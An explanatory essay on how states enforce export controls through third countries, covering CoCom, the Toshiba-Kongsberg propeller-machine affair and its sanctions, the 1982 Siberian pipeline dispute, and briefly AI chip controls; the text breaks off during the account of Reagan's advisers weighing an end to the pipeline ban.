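# Enforcing export controls through third countries, from CoCom and the Khan network to AI chips

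## Why export controls depend on third countries

An export control is a law or regulation that forbids firms to send certain goods, or the know-how behind them, out of a country without the government's permission. Since the Second World War, the United States and its allies have used such controls in peacetime to keep weapons and the means of making them away from rivals. Controls on dual-use goods, which have civilian as well as military uses, such as computers, jet engines, machine tools and semiconductors, are much more disputed than a ban on selling missiles to an enemy.

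Governments permit controlled exports by issuing licences. According to the National Academies' *Glossary* of 1987, the ordinary American licence of the 1980s lasted two years and covered a stated quantity of goods for a single recipient. Today the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses dual-use exports and investigates firms that break the rules.

A licensing official has to judge a sale from an application that names the buyer and the intended use, and sees very little once the goods have left. For example, a firm in Ohio might sell a controlled milling machine, with a valid licence, to a dealer in a friendly port. The dealer could then sell it to the trading company next door, which ships it to a naval shipyard in another country that could never have bought it directly. This is diversion, the delivery of a controlled item to a user or use other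 than the one declared. The shipment to the shipyard is also a re-export, a shipment from the country that first received the item to another country. The firm in Ohio may have broken no law. Whether the dealer did depends on the port's law, which officials there may not enforce.

Real diverters often add more steps. The National Academies describe chains of separately documented shipments in which the early documents hide the final destination and the later ones hide the country of origin. Many ports also have customs-free zones, where goods in transit do not legally count as imports and so escape inspection.

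A control is therefore roughly as strong as the least willing or least able government along the route, though even a leaky control can have some effect. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), a study for the US Congress, notes that a partial cut in supply may raise the price the target pays. But a state acting alone faces two problems. Firms elsewhere may make the same product, so exporters at home lose the sale and the buyer still gets the product. Even where no rival product exists, someone has to stop re-exports from third countries.

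The controlling state, usually the United States, writes an export control and presses others to enforce it. The target is the country that the control is meant to deprive. A third state is any other state whose help the controlling state needs, and it may be a supplier, a transit state or a host. A supplier state is home to firms that make the controlled item or an essential part of it, such as the Dutch firms that make machines for producing advanced chips. A transit state has the ports, free zones or traders through which the item passes on its way to a barred user. The United Arab Emirates was one for the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan, whose network moved nuclear equipment through Dubai. A host state has controlled AI chips on its territory that people abroad may be able to use, as Malaysia does in its data centres. Each of these states gives up something by helping, such as sales,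 port traffic or investment.

### CoCom

For most of the Cold War, Western states dealt with this problem through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which agreed limits on exports to communist countries. Its founders settled the framework in November 1949, after secret talks, and it began work on 1 January 1950. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) lists the first members as the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia joined later, bringing the membership to 17. Sweden and Switzerland, both important alternative sources of some goods on the CoCom lists, stayed out to protect their neutrality. They cooperated informally, though not always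 predictably.

American aid had much to do with this. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. A 1951 US law, the Battle Act, threatened to cut off aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc. Washington never carried out the threat, and the Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether this was because the threat had worked or because officials preferred to avoid a quarrel. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and American leverage was weakening.

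America's allies also had their own reasons to support CoCom. Casey recounts that Britain and France, worried about Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb, led the negotiations with other Europeans over the first lists. Washington thought the talks would go better that way. In 1979, long after the United States had lost the leverage of aid, European and Japanese officials still found CoCom useful. Each member government knew what the others were refusing to sell, so it had less reason to fear that a neighbour was quietly taking the business. Some West German officials thought the Japanese would be less careful without CoCom.

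CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods. Members rarely argued about the first two. The industrial list, which covered dual-use goods, had three grades. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive items without CoCom's permission. They could sell certain others up to a set quantity, and the rest if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale. According to one reconstruction, which the Office of Technology Assessment reproduces, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 170 by August 1954 as tensions eased and European members pressed for more trade.

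CoCom never published its control lists, so researchers have had to reconstruct them. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* (Kempe and Lachica 1984), a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that CoCom's Paris headquarters had no plaque and no entry in the telephone directory. Secrecy helped several European governments, which would have struggled to defend an open embargo at home, and it gave Moscow less to retaliate against.

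CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, so a single objection could block a sale. A government that wanted to let a firm sell an embargoed item asked the other members for an exception, and delegates met weekly to consider these requests. In 1977 they rejected only 31 of 1,087, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. The United States also made the most requests, 419 that year, perhaps because American firms led the world in computers. Some of its partners suspected that it held up foreign sales to give its own exporters a head start. A National Academies panel looked for evidence of this on its visits to Europe and Asia and found none, according to its report, *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987). But the panel did criticize the unanimity rule, because one member could keep an item on the list after the others had stopped believing in the control, and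 the others might then enforce it carelessly.

CoCom members relied partly on paperwork to prevent diversion. Before a sale, the buyer promised its own government that it would import the goods and re-export them only as that government's rules allowed. The government certified this promise on an import certificate, which the buyer sent to the seller, who needed it to obtain an export licence. After the goods arrived, the buyer's government could also certify delivery, so the seller's government could check that they had reached the country named in the licence. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 748* still sets out much the same steps for American importers. The system's weakness is that the exporting government has to trust the importing one to vouch for the buyer honestly and to punish a broken promise.

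CoCom was not based on a treaty. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* (released in 2008) describes it as a "gentleman's agreement" with no standing in international law. CoCom could not sanction firms or member governments. Each government wrote the agreed controls into its national law, and exporters who broke them could be prosecuted only in national courts. CoCom also depended on exporters to report their sales and on governments to pass the applications on, which the CIA considered perhaps its greatest limitation. A government could invoke its national interest and go ahead with a sale that CoCom had refused, although a State Department official knew of only about a dozen such cases in 30 years. More often, a government did not submit an awkward sale to the committee at all, as when Britain first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

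Enforcement varied accordingly. Few members investigated Western buyers before or after a sale, and the National Academies panel called the surveillance of exports to countries outside CoCom "the weakest link in the multilateral system". A CoCom subcommittee had sorted some 20 of those countries by their attitudes to CoCom's aims and by their export controls. South Korea shared the aims but lacked adequate controls, while Sweden applied some controls without sharing the aims. Singapore and Malaysia did not share them either, and applied few controls or none.

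The United States tried to close the gaps with extraterritorial controls, national rules that bind firms or goods abroad. A French company needed a new licence from Washington to re-export a product it had bought under an American licence. Allied governments saw this as an intrusion on their sovereignty, and the panel's data suggested that foreign firms often ignored the requirement. There were also gaps within CoCom. After Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment that helped to quiet its submarines, a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1987) put the responsibility for reform on allied governments.

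After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to end it, and it closed on 31 March 1994, according to the history published by the Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed it in 1996. Wassenaar coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, but it includes Russia, names no target countries and gives members no veto over one another's sales. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, judges it weaker than CoCom, and it is clearly weaker for a state trying to keep a technology from one particular rival.

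### Nuclear goods and AI chips

Nuclear export controls have a firmer legal basis than CoCom's did. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Parties also promise not to supply such states with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process it, unless inspections cover the material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1974, adds common export guidelines for governments whose firms sell these goods. It is as informal as CoCom was and leaves enforcement to its members, but it has no target bloc, and the Soviet Union took part. CoCom had no comparable inspectors, and the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) suggested drawing on IAEA practice, among other sources, for lessons in checking how buyers used CoCom goods.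 But IAEA inspections centre on nuclear material and the sites that hold it, so a workshop making metal parts, or a crate in a free port, is still mostly the local government's responsibility.

No such treaty covers AI chips, which are processors that perform the enormous numbers of parallel calculations needed to train and run large AI models. US export rules grade them by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. A data centre is a building that holds such chips, often many thousands of them, with the power, cooling and network links they need. Its customers can have remote access, which means using the chips over a network without possessing them.

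On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (BIS, 2022) justified the rules on military and human rights grounds, saying that China was using advanced computing to produce weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to improve the speed and accuracy of military decisions, and to monitor its own citizens. Exporters now needed licences for the chips and for goods going to Chinese supercomputers. BIS would by default refuse licences for equipment going to Chinese-owned factories that made chips above set technical thresholds.

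The formal notice from BIS (2022) also widened American control over some goods made in other countries. It did so through a foreign direct product rule, which controls goods made abroad if their makers used specified US technology or equipment. Despite the rule's reach, Bown warned that Dutch and Japanese firms could still take over the business that American toolmakers had to give up, unless the Dutch and Japanese governments imposed controls too. A Chinese company that cannot buy the chips may also be able to rent them in a third country. Customs officers cannot stop this because the chips stay where they are, and BIS (2026) addressed the practice in November 2026 with a rule on remote access.

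### Five tools

When a third state will not act, or cannot, the controlling state has five main tools:

- Evidence put to the government. Diplomats present what they know about a firm or shipment and ask for action, often in a demarche, a formal request or protest from one government to another.
- Penalties on firms. The controlling state can fine a foreign company or cut it off from American goods and markets. It can also press a government through its companies: under the policy of October 2022, BIS begins to list a firm as unverified if the local government has blocked an inspection for 60 days, and further delay can cost the firm its access to US technology.
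- Conditions on access to trade or technology. Here the government's own conduct decides what its country may buy, or on what terms.
- Legal duties, with help to meet them. An international obligation to pass export control laws may come with training and equipment for the officials who have to apply them. Such laws often include a catch-all control, which requires a permit even for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects a prohibited use.
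- Interdiction, which means stopping, searching or seizing a shipment before it reaches its destination. On the high seas this normally requires the consent of the flag state, the country where the ship is registered.

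## How Japan and Norway were pressed to enforce CoCom rules

In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk of Norway sold machines for cutting ship propellers, and the computers to run them, to a shipyard in Leningrad. CoCom members had agreed not to sell the Soviet Union equipment this advanced. In 1986 the United States began pressing Japan to investigate, and it took about a year to get the Japanese government to act. The United States began pressing Norway in January 1987. Both governments had already accepted the rule that the companies broke, whereas in the 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline, the United States had tried to impose controls that its allies had never agreed to.

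### The sale

*Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a Norwegian defence study, traces the sale to the autumn of 1979, when the Soviet import agency Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, seeking large computer-controlled milling machines. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989), an American law review article, connects the order with the spy ring of John Walker, a US Navy submariner. The ring had warned Moscow that the Americans were tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise.

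Wako Koeki found Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary in which the electronics group Toshiba Corporation held 50.8 per cent. Japanese export officials were already watching Wako Koeki because it traded with Vietnam, so Toshiba Machine put the sale through its usual export agent, C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses.

The order was for four MBP-110 milling machines, at a total of $17.4 million based on figures in King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Each machine was two storeys high and could shape a propeller up to 11 metres across. It could control nine axes at once, while CoCom's limit for sales to the Soviet bloc was two. An axis is a direction in which a machine tool can move or turn, and a tool that controls more axes at once can accurately cut more complicated curved surfaces.

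Each machine also needed a numerical controller, the computer that guides the cutting, and the Soviet buyers asked for Kongsberg's. Kongsberg, a state-owned arms maker, had won a Soviet order for 58 controllers in the mid-1970s. It signed the new contract, worth about $2 million, on 24 April 1981. Wicken suggests that its staff were willing to break the rules because their computer division was close to bankruptcy and needed any order it could get. The division specialized in advanced controllers, the kind it could not legally sell in the East. Many European engineers also thought CoCom's rules existed to protect American industry.

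Both companies got their export licences by lying about what they were selling. Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a two-axis model to improve Leningrad's electricity supply. Kongsberg told the Norwegian Trade Ministry that its controller was for less sophisticated machinery. Neither country's customs service had the means to check the equipment. The companies shipped the machines in a form that matched the paperwork, and Kongsberg employees restored their full capability in Leningrad. The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* gives these details from an investigation that Toshiba Corporation commissioned in 1987. MITI may have been partly to blame, since Wrubel cites press reports that one of its officials wrote Toshiba a memo on ways round the CoCom rules.

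The yard had two of the machines in place by December 1983. By then Toshiba Machine had also agreed to sell four smaller five-axis machines for $10.7 million. It left Kongsberg out of this deal and described the machines to MITI as drilling machines. Some American officials later thought the Soviet navy used the five-axis machines for submarine propellers and the bigger ones for aircraft carriers.

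In both sales, the companies openly gave Leningrad as the destination and relied on licensing officials not to look closely at the machines. Neither sale involved a transit country.

### Discovery and denial

There are two accounts of how the sale was discovered. In the first, Wako Koeki dismissed its Moscow representative, Kumagai, who threatened to expose the sale unless Toshiba paid him. Toshiba refused, and in December 1985 he wrote to CoCom in Paris. (The Christian Science Monitor says a former Wako Koeki employee wrote to MITI.) In the second, Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from a series of clues. King's College London reports a claim that they started by noticing that Soviet submarines had become quieter. The two accounts are compatible, since a letter and a set of clues could both have reached Washington.

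The best source on what followed is *The Toshiba Case* (1990), which an unnamed CIA analyst wrote for the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. In the first half of 1986, the United States presented its early intelligence to Japan in a demarche. Some senior State Department officials were in such a hurry that they left out their own Japan desk and intelligence bureau. Japan denied the allegation. In December, Fred Iklé, an under secretary of defense, presented a fuller case, which Japan also rejected, using information from Toshiba.

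When MITI questioned Toshiba Machine, the company's employees lied and began destroying documents, apparently with their president's approval, and MITI closed its inquiry. MITI's main job was to promote exports, so it had little reason to doubt a leading exporter.

In late January 1987, at a high-level CoCom meeting in Paris, American officials announced that they had evidence against both companies. Norway's representatives had not heard of Kongsberg's part before, and they did not take the accusation very seriously. The defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, later explained that several earlier American accusations against Norwegian firms had turned out to be groundless. The accusation was also less convincing because some members of the American delegation had not known it was coming. Norway's Trade Ministry then checked Kongsberg's licence applications and found no sign of a violation,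 but Kongsberg had written the applications itself, so they were unlikely to reveal one.

But Norway moved faster than Japan. On 27 February its prosecutor general ordered a police inquiry. Detectives went through Kongsberg's files on 21 March, flew to the United States at the end of the month to see the American evidence, and soon afterwards confirmed the allegation.

Japan denied it again in March. On 12 March Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who oversaw export controls, told Congress that companies from two CoCom countries had badly damaged American security, and on 20 March the *Washington Times* published an account of the sale. Wicken thinks the leak probably came from Perle's side of the Pentagon, which opposed a campaign in Congress and industry to loosen American export controls. According to Multinational Monitor (1987), a National Academy of Sciences report had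 encouraged supporters of looser controls that year, but the Toshiba disclosure then set them back.

Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, also raised the matter directly with Japan's defence minister. The Japanese government reopened its investigation in April at American urging, and on the 30th police raided 14 Toshiba Machine offices and homes and took away two roomfuls of evidence. They questioned one employee for 22 days. The company's staff began to confess, and the government accepted that they had broken CoCom's rules.

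### Punishment and reform

The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) contains dated lists, kept by State Department officials, of what each government did next. On 15 May Japan barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with 14 Soviet bloc countries for a year. It also barred C. Itoh from exporting machine tools to them for three months, although Toshiba's investigators thought the trading house had not known of the deception, and sent Wako Koeki a warning letter. King's College London estimates that the year's ban cost Toshiba Machine over $100 million, about 12 per cent of its exports. The presidents of Toshiba Machine and its parent company resigned, as did the parent's chairman.

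On 4 September, Japan's parliament raised the maximum prison sentence for export offences from three years to five, which automatically extended the time limit for prosecution to five years. It also raised the longest trade ban that officials could impose on a company from one year to three. MITI set up a council of senior officials to examine the most sensitive applications every week. The ministry had 40 people checking export licences before the affair and 62 after it, and planned to have 103 in 1988, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc*. Toshiba Corporation began to require its subsidiaries, which numbered at least 300, to get its approval before they sold strategic goods.

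In Norway, Kongsberg Trading, the subsidiary that had made the sale, closed at the end of April. Kongsberg stopped all business with the Warsaw Pact and replaced its chief executive. The government promised a new export control law that would cover goods, including those in transit, as well as services and technology. Offenders could face up to five years in prison, and prosecutors would have ten years to bring a case, up from two. Waszink (2004), in *Law Enforcement and Penalties*, dates the act to 18 December 1987.

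The time limits had already hampered both prosecutions. Norwegian police finished their first inquiry on 3 June 1987, and the two-year limit expired the next day. They had charged one of eight suspects, Kongsberg Trading's sales manager, with giving false information to the licensing authorities. Some members of Congress took this as proof that Norway was not serious. Norway had charged three Kongsberg officials by the autumn.

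Japanese prosecutors could no longer charge anyone with selling the machines because the three-year statute of limitations had expired. On 22 March 1988, the Tokyo District Court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives over parts and software the company had sent the Soviet buyers after the original sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The court fined the company 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave the executives suspended sentences of ten months and a year.

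Japan's denials had therefore done lasting harm to the case. The companies delivered the nine-axis machines in 1983 and the first half of 1984. If Japanese police had acted on the American demarche in mid-1986, at least the later deliveries would still have been recent enough to prosecute.

### The sanctions

The affair became public while Congress was writing a large trade bill and the US trade deficit, especially with Japan, was causing great resentment. Several members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer in front of the press. On 30 June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 for an amendment by Senator Jake Garn of Utah that would have banned imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg, parent companies included, for two to five years. Toshiba stood to lose up to $4 billion a year in sales. Wicken describes an odd coalition behind the sanctions, made up of supporters of strict export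 controls, protectionists, and members who championed American exporters and hoped to use the case to force open the Japanese market.

The Reagan administration opposed the bills. In the position papers of September 1987, State Department officials argued that a law requiring the president to punish allied companies would make allied governments less willing to cooperate and invite retaliation against American firms. They thought better enforcement by Japan, Norway and the rest of CoCom, which was already under way, was the best protection against another such sale.

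But the officials still wanted to be able to threaten sanctions, and then withhold them from a government that improved. Congress was also considering a bill that would have set minimum enforcement standards for CoCom members and cut off American technology and military aid to those that fell short. The officials objected that with fixed standards, exporters would know exactly how much they could get away with. They preferred to keep the standards vague and hold out "the possibility of severe" retribution.

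American agencies were already using lesser penalties. The Commerce Department delayed renewing a licence that let a Toshiba subsidiary distribute American goods, and audited the company's controls. The Pentagon reviewed contracts for which Toshiba and Kongsberg were competing. Kongsberg lost its automatic licence to buy American high technology, so it had to wait longer for components. Wicken records that many Norwegians thought the United States was imposing sanctions indirectly after the two governments had agreed not to use them.

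AT&T, General Electric, IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Motorola and Xerox were among the American companies that sided with the administration and lobbied against the Garn amendment. Some bought parts or products from Toshiba that they could not get elsewhere. Apple, for instance, bought the printer for its desktop publishing system only from Toshiba. Toshiba also employed about 4,000 people in the United States.

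The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act, which became law on 23 August 1988, was much milder than the Senate's amendment but still required the president to impose sanctions. Ronald Reagan did so in the National Archives' *Executive Order 12661* (1988), which took effect on 28 December. For three years, federal agencies could not buy from Toshiba Machine, Kongsberg Trading or their parent companies. A three-year import ban applied only to Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading, and Norway had been closing Kongsberg Trading since April 1987. Both bans had exceptions, including some for defence purchases. Toshiba Corporation could still sell televisions and computers to American consumers, but not through shops on military bases. The U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix* records a separate ban on sales in those shops, which exempted microwave ovens made in the United States.

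The Act's rule for future cases was tougher. Under *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, if a foreign company broke CoCom's controls and so gave the Soviet bloc a substantial advantage in submarine warfare, missiles or another critical field, the president had to ban the company's imports and its sales to the US government for two to five years, and open talks about compensation. The bans would extend to the company's parent and affiliates. A parent company could escape them only if it had not knowingly broken the rules and its government had an effective export control system at the time. Congress required such a system to include, among other things, adequate penalties and time limits for prosecution, technically expert licensing staff, and trained investigators. So the administration did not get its vague standards, and large companies abroad now had a direct interest in how well their governments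 enforced CoCom's rules.

### What moved Japan and Norway

The dates only partly support the view that Japan and Norway gave way because Congress threatened their companies' access to the American market. Norwegian police opened their inquiry three weeks before the *Washington Times* story and months before the Senate vote. By the end of May, Japan had raided Toshiba Machine, banned the company's trade with the Soviet bloc and set up the new screening council. Private approaches to Tokyo had failed. Newspaper coverage, growing interest in Congress and Weinberger's intervention came between Tokyo's last denial and the raid, but Congress had not yet voted on any sanctions.

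The threat of sanctions probably had more influence on what came later. Both governments drew up their new laws while the bills were before Congress. Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, took the unusual step of writing to Reagan in June to promise a stricter law, and her government gave copies of the letter to members of Congress. Holst went to Washington to lobby them in person. Wicken believes that Norwegian police went through more than 100 of Kongsberg's Soviet sales partly to show that Norway could deal with the case itself. The sanctions themselves came too late to cause any of this, becoming law nearly a year after Japan's reform and eight months after Norway's.

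Both countries also had security reasons to act, since Soviet submarines operated off their coasts. Both offered to work with the US Navy on better ways of finding them. Norway found this cooperation easier to accept than paying compensation. Norwegian politicians called talk of reparations and sanctions an impossible way for allies to treat each other, and by late summer even the conservative newspaper *Aftenposten* was criticizing the American demands.

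In March 1988 American officials said they were waiting to see whether the improvement in Japan would continue. Japan's exports to the Soviet Union were down by about 20 per cent, and one Eastern European trade official complained that Japanese companies were afraid of any contact with businesspeople from socialist countries. Takashi Murakami, of a Japanese association for trade with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, told The Christian Science Monitor that the companies were more worried about the American reaction than about security. The United States accounted for about 38 per cent of Japan's trade and the Soviet Union for 1.3 per cent. MITI still decided for itself which cases to show to the foreign ministry.

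### Other European sellers

Later in 1987 the Norwegian police published findings from Kongsberg's records showing that many companies besides Toshiba Machine had sent Kongsberg controllers to the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold Soviet buyers 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Much of the machinery had gone to military plants, which used it to help make nuclear arms and submarine propellers. The police named Ratier Forest of France, Innocenti of Italy, KTM of Britain, and Schiess, Dörries and Donauwerke of West Germany as suspects.

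Most of these sales were less serious than Toshiba's. Wicken writes that most of Kongsberg's illegal controllers could handle three axes, one more than the rules allowed, and he doubts that they helped Soviet industry much. Only three orders after 1976 included controllers for five or nine axes.

The Norwegian police had asked the other governments for help, but only West Germany answered. Britain, France, Italy and Japan ignored the requests. Japan had by then changed its law to satisfy Washington, but it would not let Norwegian detectives interview several Japanese witnesses. In Norway, Trade Ministry officials had destroyed important papers about the sales. The police also found signs that American companies might have broken the rules, and passed the information to Washington.

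A State Department spokeswoman called the report "disturbing reading". Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff met for two days with representatives of the five other countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. The consequences were small compared with those for Toshiba and Kongsberg. The 1988 Act made sanctions compulsory only for the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale and for violations committed after it became law. The president could choose to punish earlier violations, but Reagan's December 1988 order named no French, British, Italian or West German company.

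Toshiba's lawyers had already complained that Washington was singling out their client and Kongsberg, and many Japanese officials and businesspeople attributed this to the trade dispute. They had a point, and the comparison also suggests that American pressure made a difference, since three CoCom members that faced much less of it would not even answer a fellow member's police.

### How much the machines helped the Soviet navy

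Americans were angry because they believed the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to find. Estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, according to King's College London. The Pentagon at one point gave a figure of at least $1 billion. One of its officials told reporters that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over the next 15 to 20 years to make up for it. Politicians in Washington said the machines alone had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its earlier level. Senator Jesse Helms said NATO could once hear the submarines from 200 miles away but now only from ten.

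Many naval officers and engineers disagreed. The Soviet navy had been making its submarines quieter since the late 1960s through many small changes. Norway's defence research institute estimated that these changes halved the noise every three years. Vice Admiral Bruce DeMars, the US Navy's deputy chief for submarine warfare, called the recent gains "more evolutionary than revolutionary". American officials also contradicted one another about whether the propellers had become quieter before or after the sale.

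The dates of the new submarines cast doubt on the highest estimates. Norway's chief of defence listed four classes as quieter than their predecessors, but one of them, the Oscar, appeared in 1981, two years before the first Toshiba machine was in place. A submarine's machinery and its movement through the water also make noise, and Wicken concludes from the published assessments that machinery was the main source. Toshiba employees who visited the Leningrad yard said they saw a French machine there cutting the kind of twisted propeller suited to quiet submarines.

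Norwegian experts who had conferred with American colleagues gave a more limited account of the damage, which fits this evidence better. Soviet scientists already knew how to design a quiet propeller, and skilled workers could finish one by hand, as workers in the United States largely still did, but this was slow. The new machines let the Soviet Union make good propellers in quantity for a fleet of about 300 submarines. That was a serious loss for the US Navy, which was trying to keep its lead for as long as possible. But it does not justify holding the two companies responsible for the whole cost of finding quieter submarines, and the US Navy had already spent or budgeted $15 billion on new detection systems for 1983 to 1987.

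### The second allegation against Toshiba

In August 1987, when the administration thought Congress was losing interest, the CIA told the National Security Council and the State Department that it had new evidence about Toshiba Corporation itself. The agency believed that the parent company, independently of Toshiba Machine, had been involved in transferring important microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The Pentagon's intelligence agency looked at the same material and agreed. The CIA analyst describes the evidence as strong but not conclusive.

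The new allegation challenged Japan's main argument against sanctions, that Toshiba Corporation had known nothing of its subsidiary's crimes and should not be punished for them. The deputy secretary of state and the American ambassador presented the evidence to Japanese officials. The Japanese government promised a full investigation, and by October it had replied that Toshiba had done nothing wrong.

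In the machine tool case, the police had eventually found documents and obtained confessions. Here the United States had only intelligence, which can convince an analyst and still be useless to a prosecutor. The agency may be unable to reveal its source, or the intelligence may show that a transfer took place but not who in the company knew. A government that wants to protect one of its firms can reasonably ask for better proof. But Japan had given much the same answer about the milling machines in 1986 and had been wrong, so its denial did not settle the matter either.

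The analyst found American officials no more consistent. Early in the affair, the State Department and the Pentagon had used the CIA's findings to push Japan and Norway to act, and State had wanted the findings delivered as fast as possible. Now that the findings were helping supporters of sanctions in Congress, the same State Department officials insisted that all the intelligence agencies agree on every assessment, knowing that this would take longer. A deputy assistant secretary of defense said the CIA should publish and brief only what it could prove in court. Both sides also leaked information that helped their case.

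This pressure peaked in March 1988, and the analyst eventually presented all the evidence at a meeting of the agencies concerned. One official said afterwards that it had cleared up the main points. Another said that Colin Powell, then the national security adviser, had left unconvinced and worried about how thin the case was. A third remarked that the United States had sent troops into countries on less evidence. After the meeting, the other agencies stopped trying to change the CIA's assessment and instead discussed how to handle Congress.

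## Pressure on governments that had not agreed to the controls

In 1982 the United States pressured European governments over the Soviet gas pipeline for only five months. It had more success with neutral countries outside CoCom. From 1985 it could offer them easier access to American technology in return for controls like CoCom's, and by the end of 1987 Austria, Finland, Singapore, Sweden and Switzerland were receiving some of the benefits.

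### The Siberian gas pipeline

In 1978 the Soviet Union proposed a large pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies signed contracts to supply its compressors, which push the gas along the line. Their governments wanted the orders and also the gas, which would make them less dependent on other foreign suppliers. The European Community (1982) calculated that Siberian gas would provide less than 4 per cent of the Community's energy even at its peak in 1990. But President Reagan argued in a radio address (Reagan Library, 1982) that this kind of trade left Europe too dependent on Soviet energy and spared Moscow some hard economic choices.

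Poland's communist government declared martial law on 13 December 1981 and outlawed the independent trade union Solidarity. Reagan blamed the Soviet Union, and on 30 December he banned American companies from selling it equipment for transmitting and refining oil and gas. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the ban stopped General Electric from exporting the patented rotors that European companies needed for their compressors.

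But General Electric had also licensed its technology to European companies. In a second briefing, the Congressional Research Service (1982) named four licensees with Soviet contracts: AEG-Kanis of West Germany, John Brown of Britain, Nuovo Pignone of Italy and Alsthom-Atlantique of France. Only Alsthom could make the rotors itself, but if it supplied the other three, the American ban would achieve little.

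The State Department at first opposed extending the ban to subsidiaries and licensees. It still hoped to persuade the allies to adopt similar measures, according to the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30, 1981 Sanctions* (1982). An American envoy and two summit meetings failed to persuade them. On 18 June 1982, Reagan announced in his *Statement on the Extension of United States Sanctions* (1982) that the ban would cover both groups, and said the aim was "reconciliation in Poland".

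The new regulations applied to foreign companies in three ways. A company abroad needed American permission to re-export American-made oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. A company that Americans owned or controlled needed permission wherever it was registered, even if its product contained nothing American. And a company with no American owner needed permission if it used American technical data and paid royalties for them, or had promised to follow US export rules. The rules applied no matter when the data had left the United States, so they covered contracts that had been legal when the companies signed them.

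### How the four governments responded

On 30 June, Britain made an order under the Protection of Trading Interests Act, a law meant to protect British companies from this kind of foreign control. The trade minister, Peter Rees, told Parliament in July that he had protested in Washington about the threat to British jobs, particularly in Scotland. He had also asked why the United States was still selling the Soviet Union large amounts of grain and, according to Hansard (1982), was "not entirely persuaded" by the answer. The Labour opposition promised to support the government's resistance.

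On 22 July the French government ordered a company to supply the pipeline and said it "cannot accept the unilateral measures", according to Past Daily's *France Defiant Over Proposed Pipeline*. West Germany and Italy also told their companies to go ahead, though Italy was the least united of the four. Its coalition had announced a "pause for reflection" on the project the previous December, and in July one coalition politician threatened to bring down the government if it went ahead with the equipment contracts or the gas purchase, according to a cable in the Reagan Library.

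The first company to defy the ban openly was Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas, which had an order for 21 compressors. On 26 August the freighter *Borodine* left Le Havre for Riga with three of them. Appleton (1984), in the law journal article *Dresser Industries*, reports that two hours after the ship sailed, the US Commerce Department applied for an order cutting Dresser France off from all American goods and technical data, and obtained it the same day. It took the same action against Creusot-Loire, one of the pipeline's main contractors. Twelve days later it limited the ban on Dresser France to oil and gas technology.

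Over the next six weeks the department penalized four more companies. Nuovo Pignone had shipped two turbines and John Brown six, all with General Electric rotors. AEG-Kanis and another West German company, Mannesmann, had shipped two turbines with rotors made under licence. When forced to choose, the companies had sided with their own governments over the United States.

### Why Reagan lifted the ban

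By November, Reagan's advisers were discussing how to end the dispute. The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Meeting regarding the Allied Agreement on East-West Trade and Poland-related Sanctions* (1982), show that they disagreed about what the ban could still achieve. George Shultz, the secretary of state, expected the Soviet Union to finish the pipeline eventually, and thought the ban would look like a failure if it was still in force then. Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, believed the ban was as effective as it would ever be, because within a couple of years companies would find ways round it and Alsthom would take over General Electric's rotor business.

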